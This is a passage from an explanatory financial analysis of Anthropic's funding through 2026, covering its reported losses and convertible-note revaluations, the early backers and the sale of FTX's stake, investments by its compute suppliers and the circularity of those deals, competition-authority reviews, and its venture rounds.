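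### Why the $104 billion loss was mostly not spending

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about three times its revenue, but its operating loss was only $1.26 billion. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing accounted for $94.3 billion of the net loss ($72.4 billion in the first half and $21.9 billion in the third quarter). Other non-operating items made up the rest, about $8.5 billion.

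Anthropic records the notes as debt at their current value, so a rise in its share price increases its reported expenses but doesn't cost it any cash. When the notes convert, the other shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company.

In 2025, too, about $34 billion of the $42 billion net loss was a charge of this kind. The revaluation accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion loss in the third quarter, but *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes that loss largely to computing costs.

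Mowshowitz is slightly premature in treating all the notes as already converted. According to Zinner, Amazon still held $6.2 billion of older, interest-free notes that had not become shares, because converting them would have taken Amazon over a 12% limit on its ownership. Anthropic may have to repay those notes in cash or accept smaller payments from Amazon. Even so, $6.2 billion is small next to the $94.3 billion.

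### The funding gap

Anthropic's funding gap, the cash it spends minus the cash it receives from customers, shows how much outside money it needed. Neither the net loss nor the operating loss measures this properly, because the net loss includes the revaluations and the operating loss includes staff pay in shares, which uses no cash.

Cash flow from operations is a closer measure of the funding gap, although it leaves out purchases of equipment and buildings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that operations used $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and generated $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. By this measure, Anthropic had a funding gap of about $1.5 billion in the first period and none in the second, when payments from customers more than covered its running costs.

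Operating losses of about $3 billion in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025 roughly indicate the gaps for those years, though the true gaps were probably somewhat smaller. In the third quarter of 2026, day-to-day operations probably had no gap. The operating loss of $567 million included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. Excluding that charge and pay in shares, Anthropic made about $2.5 billion.

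Mowshowitz puts the total Anthropic had raised at about $141 billion, with $131 billion still on hand. The difference suggests that Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money in more than five years. This is consistent with its operating losses from the start of 2024 to June 2026, which add up to $11.7 billion, including some non-cash costs.

Anthropic spent about $29 billion on compute alone between the start of 2023 and September 2026. Its sales since the start of 2024 came to about $38 billion, so customers paid for most of its spending.

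### Why Anthropic had $131 billion on hand

The $131 billion may mean that Anthropic did not yet need most of what it had raised. It had reached the frontier with about $10 billion of investors' money, and its sales covered its running costs by early 2026.

Anthropic also didn't have to buy all its own machines. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion that other companies borrowed for Anthropic's expansion. About $34.5 billion was for AI chips designed by Google, and $15.2 billion was for building five data centers. Anthropic pays to use these over several years, so it did not have to raise the full cost up front.

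This reading relies on hindsight, because nobody knew how well 2026 would go. Anthropic ended 2025 with only $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, so more than $100 billion of the later total arrived in 2026. In the first nine months of that year, its operating costs were about $29 billion, excluding share-based pay and the donation charge. If sales had stayed at their late-2025 level of about $2 billion a quarter, those costs would have exceeded sales by roughly $23 billion. Anthropic would have spent less on serving customers and could have cut back elsewhere, but it would still have used most of its cash. The money it held at the start of the year was therefore a sensible precaution, whether or not the later rounds were.

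The $131 billion can also be read as a reserve against future bills. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in total commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, EconoTimes reports. If Anthropic pays that amount, its other cash costs stay near their third-quarter level of about $19 billion a year, and sales stay at $68 billion a year, it would spend about $21 billion more than it takes in that year. If sales fell by half, the gap would be about $55 billion.

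The $131 billion would cover either shortfall for that year, and the IPO later raised about $79.4 billion more. But much larger payments are due in subsequent years, so a reserve that looks ample for one bad year could run out in two or three. This makes the second reading more convincing for the money raised in 2026, and that reading also fits Amodei's description of fundraising as a buffer.

However, Anthropic chose to take on those bills, so they don't show how much capital a frontier lab needs. If it keeps using compute as it did in the first half of 2026, most of the new capacity will go to developing models, and keeping up with the leaders will cost far more than the $10 billion it had used so far.

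## The first backers, 2021 to early 2023

Anthropic's first two funding rounds brought in $704 million, about half a percent of the $141 billion that, by Mowshowitz's count, it had raised by October 2026. Much of that early money came from people who feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic. About 70% of the $704 million came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, at a time when he was defrauding his customers.

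### The two rounds

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in May 2021. The other investors the company named were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; James McClave; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation.

Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*, a machine-written profile, traces Tallinn's worry about AI to the influence in 2009 of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Since then Tallinn has paid for safety research and bought shares in companies that develop AI. Buying shares can make sense for someone with his fears, because it gives careful developers a better chance against careless ones and may give the investor some influence.

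Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which gives more to AI safety than Tallinn does. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's early funding, describes both men as well-known investors in effective altruist circles. Schmidt had no such reputation, so a shared fear of AI was probably not a condition of investing. Still, Dario Amodei welcomed "investors that support us in this mission" when Anthropic announced the round, and said the company would focus on research for now.

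Anthropic announced the $580 million Series B on April 29, 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX, also invested. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, but Anthropic did not name Moskovitz or Schmidt this time.

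The company then had about 40 employees, so it had raised more than $14 million per employee, which would have taken many years to spend on salaries. Anthropic planned to spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of models that need a lot of computation. Amodei said the company would examine how both capabilities and safety problems emerge unpredictably as models grow. This was an early form of the argument for frontier safety research, and the research already required far more money than most research groups ever receive.

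The backers received shares, but neither of Anthropic's announcements mentioned board seats, voting rights or conditions on how it used the money. If the backers also obtained a formal right to slow Anthropic down, neither side has made it public.

### How FTX bought its stake and lost it

Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, bought his stake through Alameda in October 2021, Huxiu reports, about six months before Anthropic announced the round. He paid $500 million for 13.56% of the company, which implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion. Mutual acquaintances had introduced him to Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, and the two shared concerns about the risks of powerful AI, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*.

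Bankman-Fried's shares reportedly carried no votes, so he would have had no formal say in the company. Even with votes, a 13.56% stake could not have outvoted the other shareholders. Outsiders did not know the shares were non-voting when FTX failed, because Anthropic's governing documents were not public. One commenter in *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, a discussion on the effective altruism forum, could only guess that they might be.

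In November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, exposing an $8 billion shortfall in customer accounts, and the exchange went bankrupt. Bankman-Fried had been illegally using customers' money to make investments and gain political influence. A judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Anthropic already had the $500 million, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators had no loan to call in because Anthropic had sold shares instead of borrowing. The administrators took over the shares and looked for buyers so they could repay customers. They recovered more than two and a half times what Bankman-Fried had paid, though the forum commenter had expected them to struggle to recover even the original price.

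The administrators sold FTX's stake in two parts, both at about $30 a share. In March 2024 they agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, a vehicle linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. Other buyers included funds managed by Fidelity, the Ford Foundation, and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had begun his career.

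The administrators disclosed the second sale in a court filing on May 31, 2024, as reported in BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale*. The remaining 15 million shares sold for $452 million. G Squared, a venture capital firm, bought 4.5 million of them for about $135 million, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. Some creditors disputed the sale, arguing that the shares should benefit FTX's customers.

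Together, the sales raised about $1.34 billion, none of which went to Anthropic. Grigera Naón attributes the entire purchase to Jane Street, but The Block puts the firm's part at $100 million.

The sales also show that a founding investor's motives do little to protect a company in the long run. Bankman-Fried, who shared Amodei's fears, had held the largest outside stake from the first two rounds. Within three years, that stake belonged to an Abu Dhabi fund, trading and investment firms, and a range of other buyers. Some of them may care about AI risk, but the administrators had to choose them in the creditors' interests. The new owners may also have more power than Bankman-Fried had. By 2026, Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares generally became voting shares when their holder sold them to an unaffiliated buyer. If FTX's shares carried a similar term, the sales gave votes to investors Anthropic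 had not chosen.

### What the stake would have been worth

Estimates of what FTX's stake would have been worth at the IPO differ by tens of billions of dollars, mainly because they treat dilution differently. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplies the 7.84% stake that FTX held by 2024 by a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That ignores the shares Anthropic issued between 2024 and the IPO.

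Valuing the stake by its number of shares avoids the problem, because the price of a share already reflects how many shares exist. FTX held 44.54 million shares, according to Huxiu. At the IPO price of $83, they would be worth only $3.7 billion, but Huxiu estimates more than $30 billion at the slightly lower prices Anthropic proposed before the IPO. That estimate fits the share count only if Anthropic had split each old share into about ten new ones. Grigera Naón's figure of $35 billion for the stake fits the same ratio.

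Assuming a ten-for-one split, FTX would have owned 445.4 million shares if it had kept all its shares and bought no more. Its stake would have been roughly 2.5% of Anthropic, down from 13.56% in 2021, and worth about $37 billion, 74 times what Bankman-Fried paid. The following values for individual buyers assume the same split and that they kept everything they bought.

| Buyer | Paid in 2024 | Old shares (millions) | Value at the IPO price |
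|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International | $500 million | 16.6 | $13.8 billion |
| G Squared | $135 million | 4.5 | $3.7 billion |
| Jane Street | $100 million | 3.3 | $2.7 billion |
| All buyers | $1.34 billion | 44.5 | $37.0 billion |

Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, bought $50 million of FTX's Anthropic shares and values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. At about $30 each, $50 million would have bought shares worth about $1.4 billion at the IPO price. His figure dates from after trading began, so it may reflect a much higher market price, or he may be counting other shares.

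Bankman-Fried has criticized the administrators for selling the Anthropic shares. With hindsight they gave up more than $35 billion, but they sold at a valuation of about $17 billion, and nobody in 2024 could have been confident that the company would be worth $1.5 trillion within three years. The administrators' job was to repay people who had lost their deposits. Keeping the shares would have made those people wait while their money depended on a single start-up.

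### Why this kind of money ran out

FTX's collapse removed the backer who had supplied most of Anthropic's money. The other investors in the first two rounds had put in a total of about $204 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than twice that amount, $433 million, on compute in 2023 alone.

In its 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic reportedly expected to spend even more on its next model, about $1 billion over 18 months. Tallinn could hardly have paid for that himself, since a public estimate cited by Longterm Wiki put his fortune at $900 million to $1 billion in 2019. Longterm Wiki also puts his lifetime giving to AI safety at more than $150 million, about what Anthropic was spending on compute every day and a half by the third quarter of 2026.

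Moskovitz and Schmidt were much richer, with fortunes of very roughly $10 billion or more each, and either could have paid for a $1 billion model. But a frontier developer then has to train the next model, which costs more. A donor who had promised to cover the company's losses would have faced a larger bill each year, with no way of knowing when the losses would end. Moskovitz would also have had to take the money from the other causes he supports.

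A few very rich people could in theory have supplied the roughly $10 billion of investors' cash that Anthropic had used by the autumn of 2026. But they would have had to stake most of their wealth on one company, and nobody in 2023 could have known that $10 billion would be enough. Bankman-Fried was the only backer who had shown he would put half a billion dollars into Anthropic at once, and his apparent wealth came partly from other people's deposits.

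The money ran out because Anthropic wanted to stay at the frontier. A small laboratory that spent $20 million a year on staff and $50 million on compute, to use invented figures, could have operated for about ten years on the $704 million from the first two rounds. But its models would soon have fallen well behind the best ones. Staying at the frontier therefore meant finding investors who did not need to share the founders' fears. Google was the first big one, around the start of 2023, and the venture firms of the Series C followed in May.

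### Whether the backers restrained Anthropic

Anthropic held Claude back for about a year before releasing it in March 2023, which is the best evidence of its restraint. During most of that time, its known shareholders were largely people who took AI risk seriously and did not publicly press the company for a product. Investors who wanted quick sales might have objected to withholding a working chatbot.

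However, Anthropic chose these investors, and its founders already held the views that led them to wait. The backers may only have tolerated a decision that the founders would have made anyway. It is just as hard to tell why the delay ended. FTX, Anthropic's largest backer, went bankrupt in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became a very successful competitor. Either event would have been a reason to start selling Claude.

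Tallinn's record since then suggests that the backers had little control. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, published the letter. He also said that year that he was not sure Anthropic, or anyone else, should be working on such dangerous technology. Anthropic, which he had helped to start, was meanwhile raising money to go faster, and its pitch deck leaked that April.

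An early investor without a veto has one main power, which is to refuse to invest again. That threat matters while a company has few other sources of money. Once Google and venture firms were willing to invest, Anthropic didn't need more money from Tallinn, and his existing shares gave him no power to stop it from training a model.

Those shares also gave the early backers a reason to want Anthropic to grow. Longterm Wiki estimates that Tallinn's stake has gained $2 billion to $6 billion or more in value. The estimate is rough, but even its lower end is about 13 times the $150 million he is known to have given to AI safety. He gave $51 million in 2024, 86% of it for AI safety, and his gains could fund much more. Moskovitz reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. This removes much of his personal interest in the share price, although the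 nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

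## Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as investors and suppliers

The largest investors to follow Anthropic's first backers were companies that sell computing. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who gain only if the shares rise, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also earn money by renting data centers to Anthropic and by taking a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud marketplaces. They also offer their own AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) quotes Anthropic as telling investors that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Nvidia makes many of the chips in the data centers Anthropic rents.

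### What each company paid and received

| Deal | Paid at once | Promised for later | Instrument | What the supplier gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first stake | about $300 million | n/a | non-voting shares | early place as cloud supplier |
| Google, 2023 to 2025 | over $3 billion in stages, including the first stake | $750 million, due September 2025 | non-voting shares and convertible notes | compute sales; Claude on its Vertex AI service |
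| Amazon, 2023 | $1.25 billion | $2.75 billion | convertible notes | compute sales; Claude on its Bedrock service |
| Amazon, 2024 | about $1.3 billion | about $2.7 billion | convertible notes | role as main cloud and training partner |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | not disclosed | up to $5 billion in all | preferred shares, at least in part | $30 billion order for its Azure cloud |
| Nvidia, November 2025 | not disclosed | up to $10 billion in all | preferred shares, at least in part | demand for its chips; joint design work |
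| Google, spring 2026 | $10 billion | up to $30 billion | non-voting preferred shares first | larger long-term compute contracts |
| Amazon, April 2026 | $5 billion | up to $20 billion | non-voting preferred shares first | over $100 billion of cloud orders |

Press reports in early 2023 put Google's first investment in Anthropic at about $300 million. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later learned that the companies had first signed a side letter, a private contract containing some of the partnership's terms, in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Google bought non-voting shares several times and also lent Anthropic money through convertible notes.

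Google then announced plans to invest $2 billion in total, according to Mobile World Live, which put its existing stake at 10%. An unredacted court document that Anthropic's lawyers sent to The New York Times later revealed that Google owned about 14%, according to Siegler's *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*. By then, Google had invested more than $3 billion and was due to lend another $750 million in September 2025.

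Amazon invested an initial $1.25 billion of a promised $4 billion in September 2023, according to the data site Kando. It promised another $4 billion in 2024. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which relies on company filings, reports that Amazon had paid the full $8 billion by the end of 2025, all of it for convertible notes. Game Industry Library (2025) lists $1.3 billion of that in the second quarter of 2025 and a planned $1.4 billion in the fourth. If Amazon finished paying the first $4 billion before starting on the second, it must have paid the remaining $1.3 billion or so when the second deal began.

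In return, Anthropic agreed to offer its models on Bedrock for the long term and to license them for Amazon's own services. Neither arrangement was exclusive.

On November 18, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic and Nvidia would also work together to make Claude run better on Nvidia's chips and to fit future chips to Claude. Anthropic did not state in the announcement how much cash would arrive at once or in what form. AllMind reports that a portion arrived in February 2026 as part of Anthropic's $30 billion Series G. The deal made Claude the only frontier model on all three big clouds. In *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025), Axios took this as a sign of how closely tied competing developers and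 suppliers were becoming.

The deals of spring 2026 were much larger. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March, Amazon bought $5 billion under one signed in April, and both promised to invest more. Amazon's announcement included a commitment by Anthropic to buy more than $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over ten years. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* says the arrangement locks Anthropic into Amazon's Trainium AI chips through their fourth generation.

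### Why the announced totals differ from the S-1

News reports in April put Amazon's deal at up to $25 billion and Google's at up to $40 billion, a figure Fortune (2026) repeated in June. The S-1, as Zinner summarizes it, gives smaller amounts. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares and could provide up to $15 billion more, for a total of up to $20 billion. Google bought $10 billion and could provide up to $20 billion more, for a total of up to $30 billion.

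Amazon put its missing $5 billion into the Series H round in May, which reduced the money it had still promised from $20 billion to $15 billion. Google's missing $10 billion probably went into the same round. Anthropic said the Series H included $15 billion that "hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies, had already committed, but named only Amazon's $5 billion. Microsoft could not have supplied the other $10 billion alone, because it had promised at most $5 billion in total and had already paid part of that. If Google supplied it, the $30 billion Google had promised for later would have fallen to $20 billion, the figure in the S-1.

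Amazon had invested $18 billion in cash by the end of June 2026. Google had invested about $14 billion, or $24 billion if it supplied the rest of the hyperscaler money. Depending on Google's figure and how much Microsoft and Nvidia paid, the four companies invested about $32 billion to $57 billion in total, or 23% to 40% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October. Anthropic depended heavily on its suppliers for capital but raised most of it from other investors.

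### Money that arrives on conditions

Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion. Zinner ties these steps to milestones that Anthropic meets, but Amazon's quarterly report, quoted by AllMind, says the money becomes available "as we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity", where "we" means Amazon. So Amazon has to provide more money only once it has delivered more computing, which is also when Anthropic's bills from Amazon go up. The offer expires 30 months after an event such as the IPO.

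Anthropic can ask for Google's money until December 2030. The money depends on certain compute agreements with other companies and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has beaten every revenue target so far. If it misses one, Google can defer the money tied to that target.

This makes Google's promise a poor reserve, because Anthropic would need outside money most after a fall in sales, when Google could withhold it. Amazon's promise is more useful in a bad year, if Amazon's data centers open on time. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filed contracts black out Google's revenue targets and Amazon's units of capacity, so the public can't tell how demanding either set of conditions is.

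### Ownership caps and Amazon's interest-free notes

The contracts limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%. The S-1 showed that each investor can waive its own limit, although Fortune had called Google's a hard cap in June. The limits therefore protect the investors, perhaps from the accounting or legal consequences of a bigger stake, more than they protect Anthropic. Anthropic is better protected by the terms of Amazon's and Google's shares, which carry no votes in ordinary matters.

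Amazon's cap is also why $6.2 billion of its $8 billion in early notes remained an interest-free loan. When the notes mature, Amazon can choose to deduct the amount due on them from money it owes Anthropic instead of taking cash. If Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion for sales of Claude and Anthropic owed Amazon $1 billion on maturing notes, Amazon could pay Anthropic just $1 billion.

Amazon lent Anthropic $6.2 billion through convertible notes, and the right to convert them is worth far more. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion on September 30, 2026, while Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. Some difference is normal, since a borrower allows for the chance that it won't repay, but Cape Fear Advisors could not explain a gap of $15.7 billion.

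Amazon has a strong incentive to make room for the notes to convert, either by selling other shares or by waiving the cap. Anthropic's November filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% after the IPO and Google 13.7%. Prices and values from Cape Fear Advisors imply that Amazon's preferred shares and notes would together become about 3.5 billion shares, or some 19% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion at $83 a share. The projection therefore seems to leave part of the notes unconverted, yet it still exceeds the 12% cap. Amazon may have agreed to waive the cap, or the contract may count shares differently from the filing's ownership table. EconoTimes reports the projection without explaining the difference.

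These stakes are also hard to follow in the companies' own accounts. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 financial or supply relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to Anthropic as "a private company". Anthropic's lists of principal shareholders and related parties cover holders of voting shares, so they leave out Amazon and Google, two of its largest owners.

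### Following a dollar around the circle

Critics call deals like these circular because the money a supplier invests can come back to it as sales. The Microsoft and Nvidia deal shows how far this is true.

Suppose Microsoft pays Anthropic $1 for new shares, and Anthropic later spends that dollar renting computers on Azure. Microsoft gets its dollar back as revenue and still owns the shares, but it has to supply the computing. If that costs Microsoft 80 cents in chips, power and buildings (an invented figure), it has in effect bought $1 of Anthropic shares for 80 cents.

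Nvidia's investment returns to it less directly. Nvidia buys shares in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft, and Microsoft spends part of the payment on Nvidia's chips. If Microsoft spends 50 cents of each dollar this way (also an invented figure), half of Nvidia's investment comes back as sales. Nvidia can also gain from Anthropic's other suppliers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, puts the capacity deals that use Nvidia's chips at up to about $206 billion, about 20 times the maximum investment Nvidia promised in 2025.

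Microsoft could have given Anthropic a $5 billion discount on the $30 billion Azure order instead of buying $5 billion of its shares. Anthropic would have kept the same amount of cash, but Microsoft would have reported $25 billion of revenue instead of $30 billion. Investing the money makes demand for Microsoft's cloud look stronger. People who add the $15 billion investment to the $30 billion order also count some of the same dollars twice.

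If customers lose interest in Claude, a supplier that has invested in Anthropic can lose a large buyer just as its shares in that buyer fall. The supplier's own shareholders may not have realized that so much of its growth depended on one company. These investments already have a large effect on reported profits. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $30.3 billion, which included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic. In the second quarter, after the Series H raised Anthropic's share price, Amazon marked up its preferred shares in the company by another $50.5 billion.

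Broadcom's financing is more circular than anything Microsoft or Nvidia agreed to. Broadcom leases AI equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, so it can report Anthropic as a busy customer long before Anthropic has paid. The contract rules out paying any of that money to Anthropic in cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying. At that rate, $10 billion of rent would grow into a debt of about $15.6 billion in five years.

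Still, the suppliers' investments cover only part of what Anthropic has committed to spend on cloud computing. Even if it spent all $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia on Azure, it would need another $15 billion to pay for the original order. It has since raised its minimum commitment to Microsoft to $44.9 billion, so the gap is now about $30 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up minimum payments of $276.2 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If every condition were met, the investments those three companies had announced by spring 2026 would come to about $82 billion, or 30% of those payments. The rest has to come from customers, or from other investors who expect customers to pay eventually.

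The share of Anthropic's compute bill paid by investors has fallen quickly. In 2024 compute cost about six times the company's revenue, so investors must have covered at least four-fifths of the bill. Amazon and Google were among its main sources of cash, and the criticism that suppliers were funding purchases of their own services was largely fair. In 2025 investors covered at least 37% of the bill. By the first half of 2026 customers were covering all of it, and the suppliers' recent investments were mostly unspent.

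Some customers pay Anthropic through its suppliers' cloud marketplaces, which can make its finances look more circular than they are. The marketplaces mostly collect money from other businesses and pass it on after taking a fee. Sales through them rose from 11% of revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, then slipped to 44% in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives 48% for the first half of the year, which implies about 40% in the third quarter. PitchBook (2026) warns that Amazon and Google are both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue, so a retreat by either would hurt it on both counts. If Anthropic lost a marketplace, it would lose a route to the customers who buy there, but many of them could still buy from it directly or through another cloud.

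The suppliers also did not set Anthropic's valuation on their own. They provided $15 billion of the $65 billion Series H, and investors with no computing to sell provided most of the rest. Those investors could be wrong about Anthropic's future, but they would have no cloud sales to offset their losses if they were.

The circularity therefore matters most for the future. Revenue from customers could cover Anthropic's bills in 2026, but its contracts commit it to much larger bills for years to come. If customer revenue doesn't cover those, the suppliers' investments will only have delayed the shortfall.

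### What the competition authorities found

British and American regulators looked at these deals when they were much smaller. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. It had to decide whether either company had gained "material influence" over Anthropic, meaning enough sway over its commercial decisions to count as a kind of merger even without control. WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* (2025) lists the signs the CMA looks for in AI partnerships, including dependence on an investor for computing and an exclusive deal to distribute the developer's models.

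Unlike an ordinary shareholder, Amazon could consult with Anthropic and advise it on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on the Amazon deal, if anyone might take control of Anthropic, Amazon also had a right to hear about it first and time to make a counteroffer. In a passage reproduced by Competition Intelligence (2024), the CMA wrote that such rights could in principle contribute to material influence.

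The CMA never decided whether they did. Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million, and the two companies together supplied less than 25% of any relevant UK market, so the CMA had no power to take the case further. Amazon welcomed the decision, and the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* quoted its spokesperson as saying that by investing in Anthropic "we're helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI".

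The CMA did reach a view on Google, saying the evidence "did not indicate that Google has the ability to exercise material influence", as quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation*. Google had similar rights to be consulted and to give advice. The law firm Weil writes that the CMA put particular weight on the computing and distribution contracts not being exclusive. An Anthropic spokesperson told the East Anglian Daily Times that Anthropic "is an independent company".

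In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. The staff found that the deals required the developers to spend much of the invested money on the investors' cloud services. They warned that such partnerships could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers, limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a rival. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

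The Google decision is the best evidence that a strategic investor did not control Anthropic, since the CMA had seen the private side letter. The Amazon decision is little evidence either way, because the CMA based it on size. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and if even 0.3% of that came from the UK, it would have passed the £70 million threshold.

The reasoning about exclusivity holds up less well now, because Anthropic must pay each of the three clouds a large minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. It can still use other clouds, and has more to choose from now that Microsoft is a supplier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it can move work between different makers' chips according to price and performance. But moving work from Amazon to Google saves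 little if Anthropic still owes Amazon. The minimum payments give each supplier a secure income more than a say in Anthropic's decisions, and no regulator has yet published a finding on whether they also create the kind of dependence the CMA had in mind.

### The $26 billion purchase at the IPO

In November 2026, alongside Anthropic's public offering, seven suppliers bought 313 million non-voting Class N shares for about $26 billion in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers. Anthropic (2026) named the suppliers as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, the chip designer AMD, the memory maker Micron, and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips.

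Amazon was absent. It was already projected to own more than its 12% cap, and a separate arrangement lets it receive non-voting shares as Anthropic draws on the remaining $15 billion.

Google was due to provide about $10 billion of the $26 billion, or 38%, as part of the money it had already promised in the spring. By using this option, Google reduced what Anthropic could still ask it for from $20 billion to about $10 billion. Anthropic got the money sooner and without having to meet further revenue targets, but its total support from Google did not grow. The other six buyers provided about $16 billion.

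All seven suppliers paid $83 a share, the same price as the public, and Oreskovic reports that they had agreed to pay the IPO price before it was set. Their commitment may have reassured other investors. But the public offering reached $93.5 billion after the banks exercised their option on extra shares, more than three times what the suppliers spent, so most of the money raised at that price came from other investors.

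## The venture rounds and the rising valuation

Investors that don't sell computing supplied most of Anthropic's capital before the IPO. Nearly all of their money came through six rounds, from Series C in May 2023 to Series H in May 2026, which raised $112.7 billion in total. The last three rounds raised $108 billion of that within nine months. These totals include some money from computing suppliers, such as the $15 billion from cloud companies in Series H.

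| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investors | Post-money valuation | Run-rate revenue stated | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | not stated; about $4.6 to $5 billion | not stated | about 9% to 10% |
| D | early 2024 | $750 million | Menlo Ventures | $18.4 billion (press reports) | n/a | 4.1% |
| E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed | $61.5 billion | not stated | 5.7% |
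| F | September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ | $183 billion | over $5 billion | 7.1% |
| G | February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC, Coatue | $380 billion | $14 billion | 7.9% |
| H | May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | $965 billion | over $47 billion | 6.7% |

The share sold is the amount divided by the valuation, assuming all the money bought new shares. The other figures for Series E to H come from Anthropic's announcements.

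Anthropic gave no valuation for Series C, but it can be estimated from two reports on the next round. Heeter, Gardizy and Mascarenhas reported in *Anthropic to Raise $750 Million in Menlo Ventures-Led Deal* that a valuation of $15 billion before the new money would be more than three times the spring 2023 valuation. OODA Loop described the final valuation of $18.4 billion as nearly four times the earlier figure. If both are right, Series C valued the company at between $4.6 billion and $5 billion.

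According to OODA Loop, Series D began because Menlo Ventures, which already owned shares, wanted more before a larger round that it expected later in 2024. Menlo used a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools other people's money for a single purchase. Because an investor's demand prompted the round, it is poor evidence of how much capital Anthropic needed at the time. The round was also small compared with the investments from Anthropic's suppliers, Amazon and Google, which made up $6 billion of the $7.3 billion that The Decoder counts over about a year.

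Adding $750 million to $15 billion gives $15.75 billion, well short of $18.4 billion. Best of AI, a site that summarizes news by machine, reports that $1.25 billion of Amazon's convertible notes and $500 million of Google's converted into shares in the same round, which would bring the total to $17.5 billion. The price may also have risen during the talks, since one of Heeter and colleagues' sources expected it to top $18 billion. If the notes did convert in that round, investors received new shares worth $2.5 billion, or 13.6% of the company, more than three times the stake that the $750 million bought.

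### How a higher price made capital cheaper

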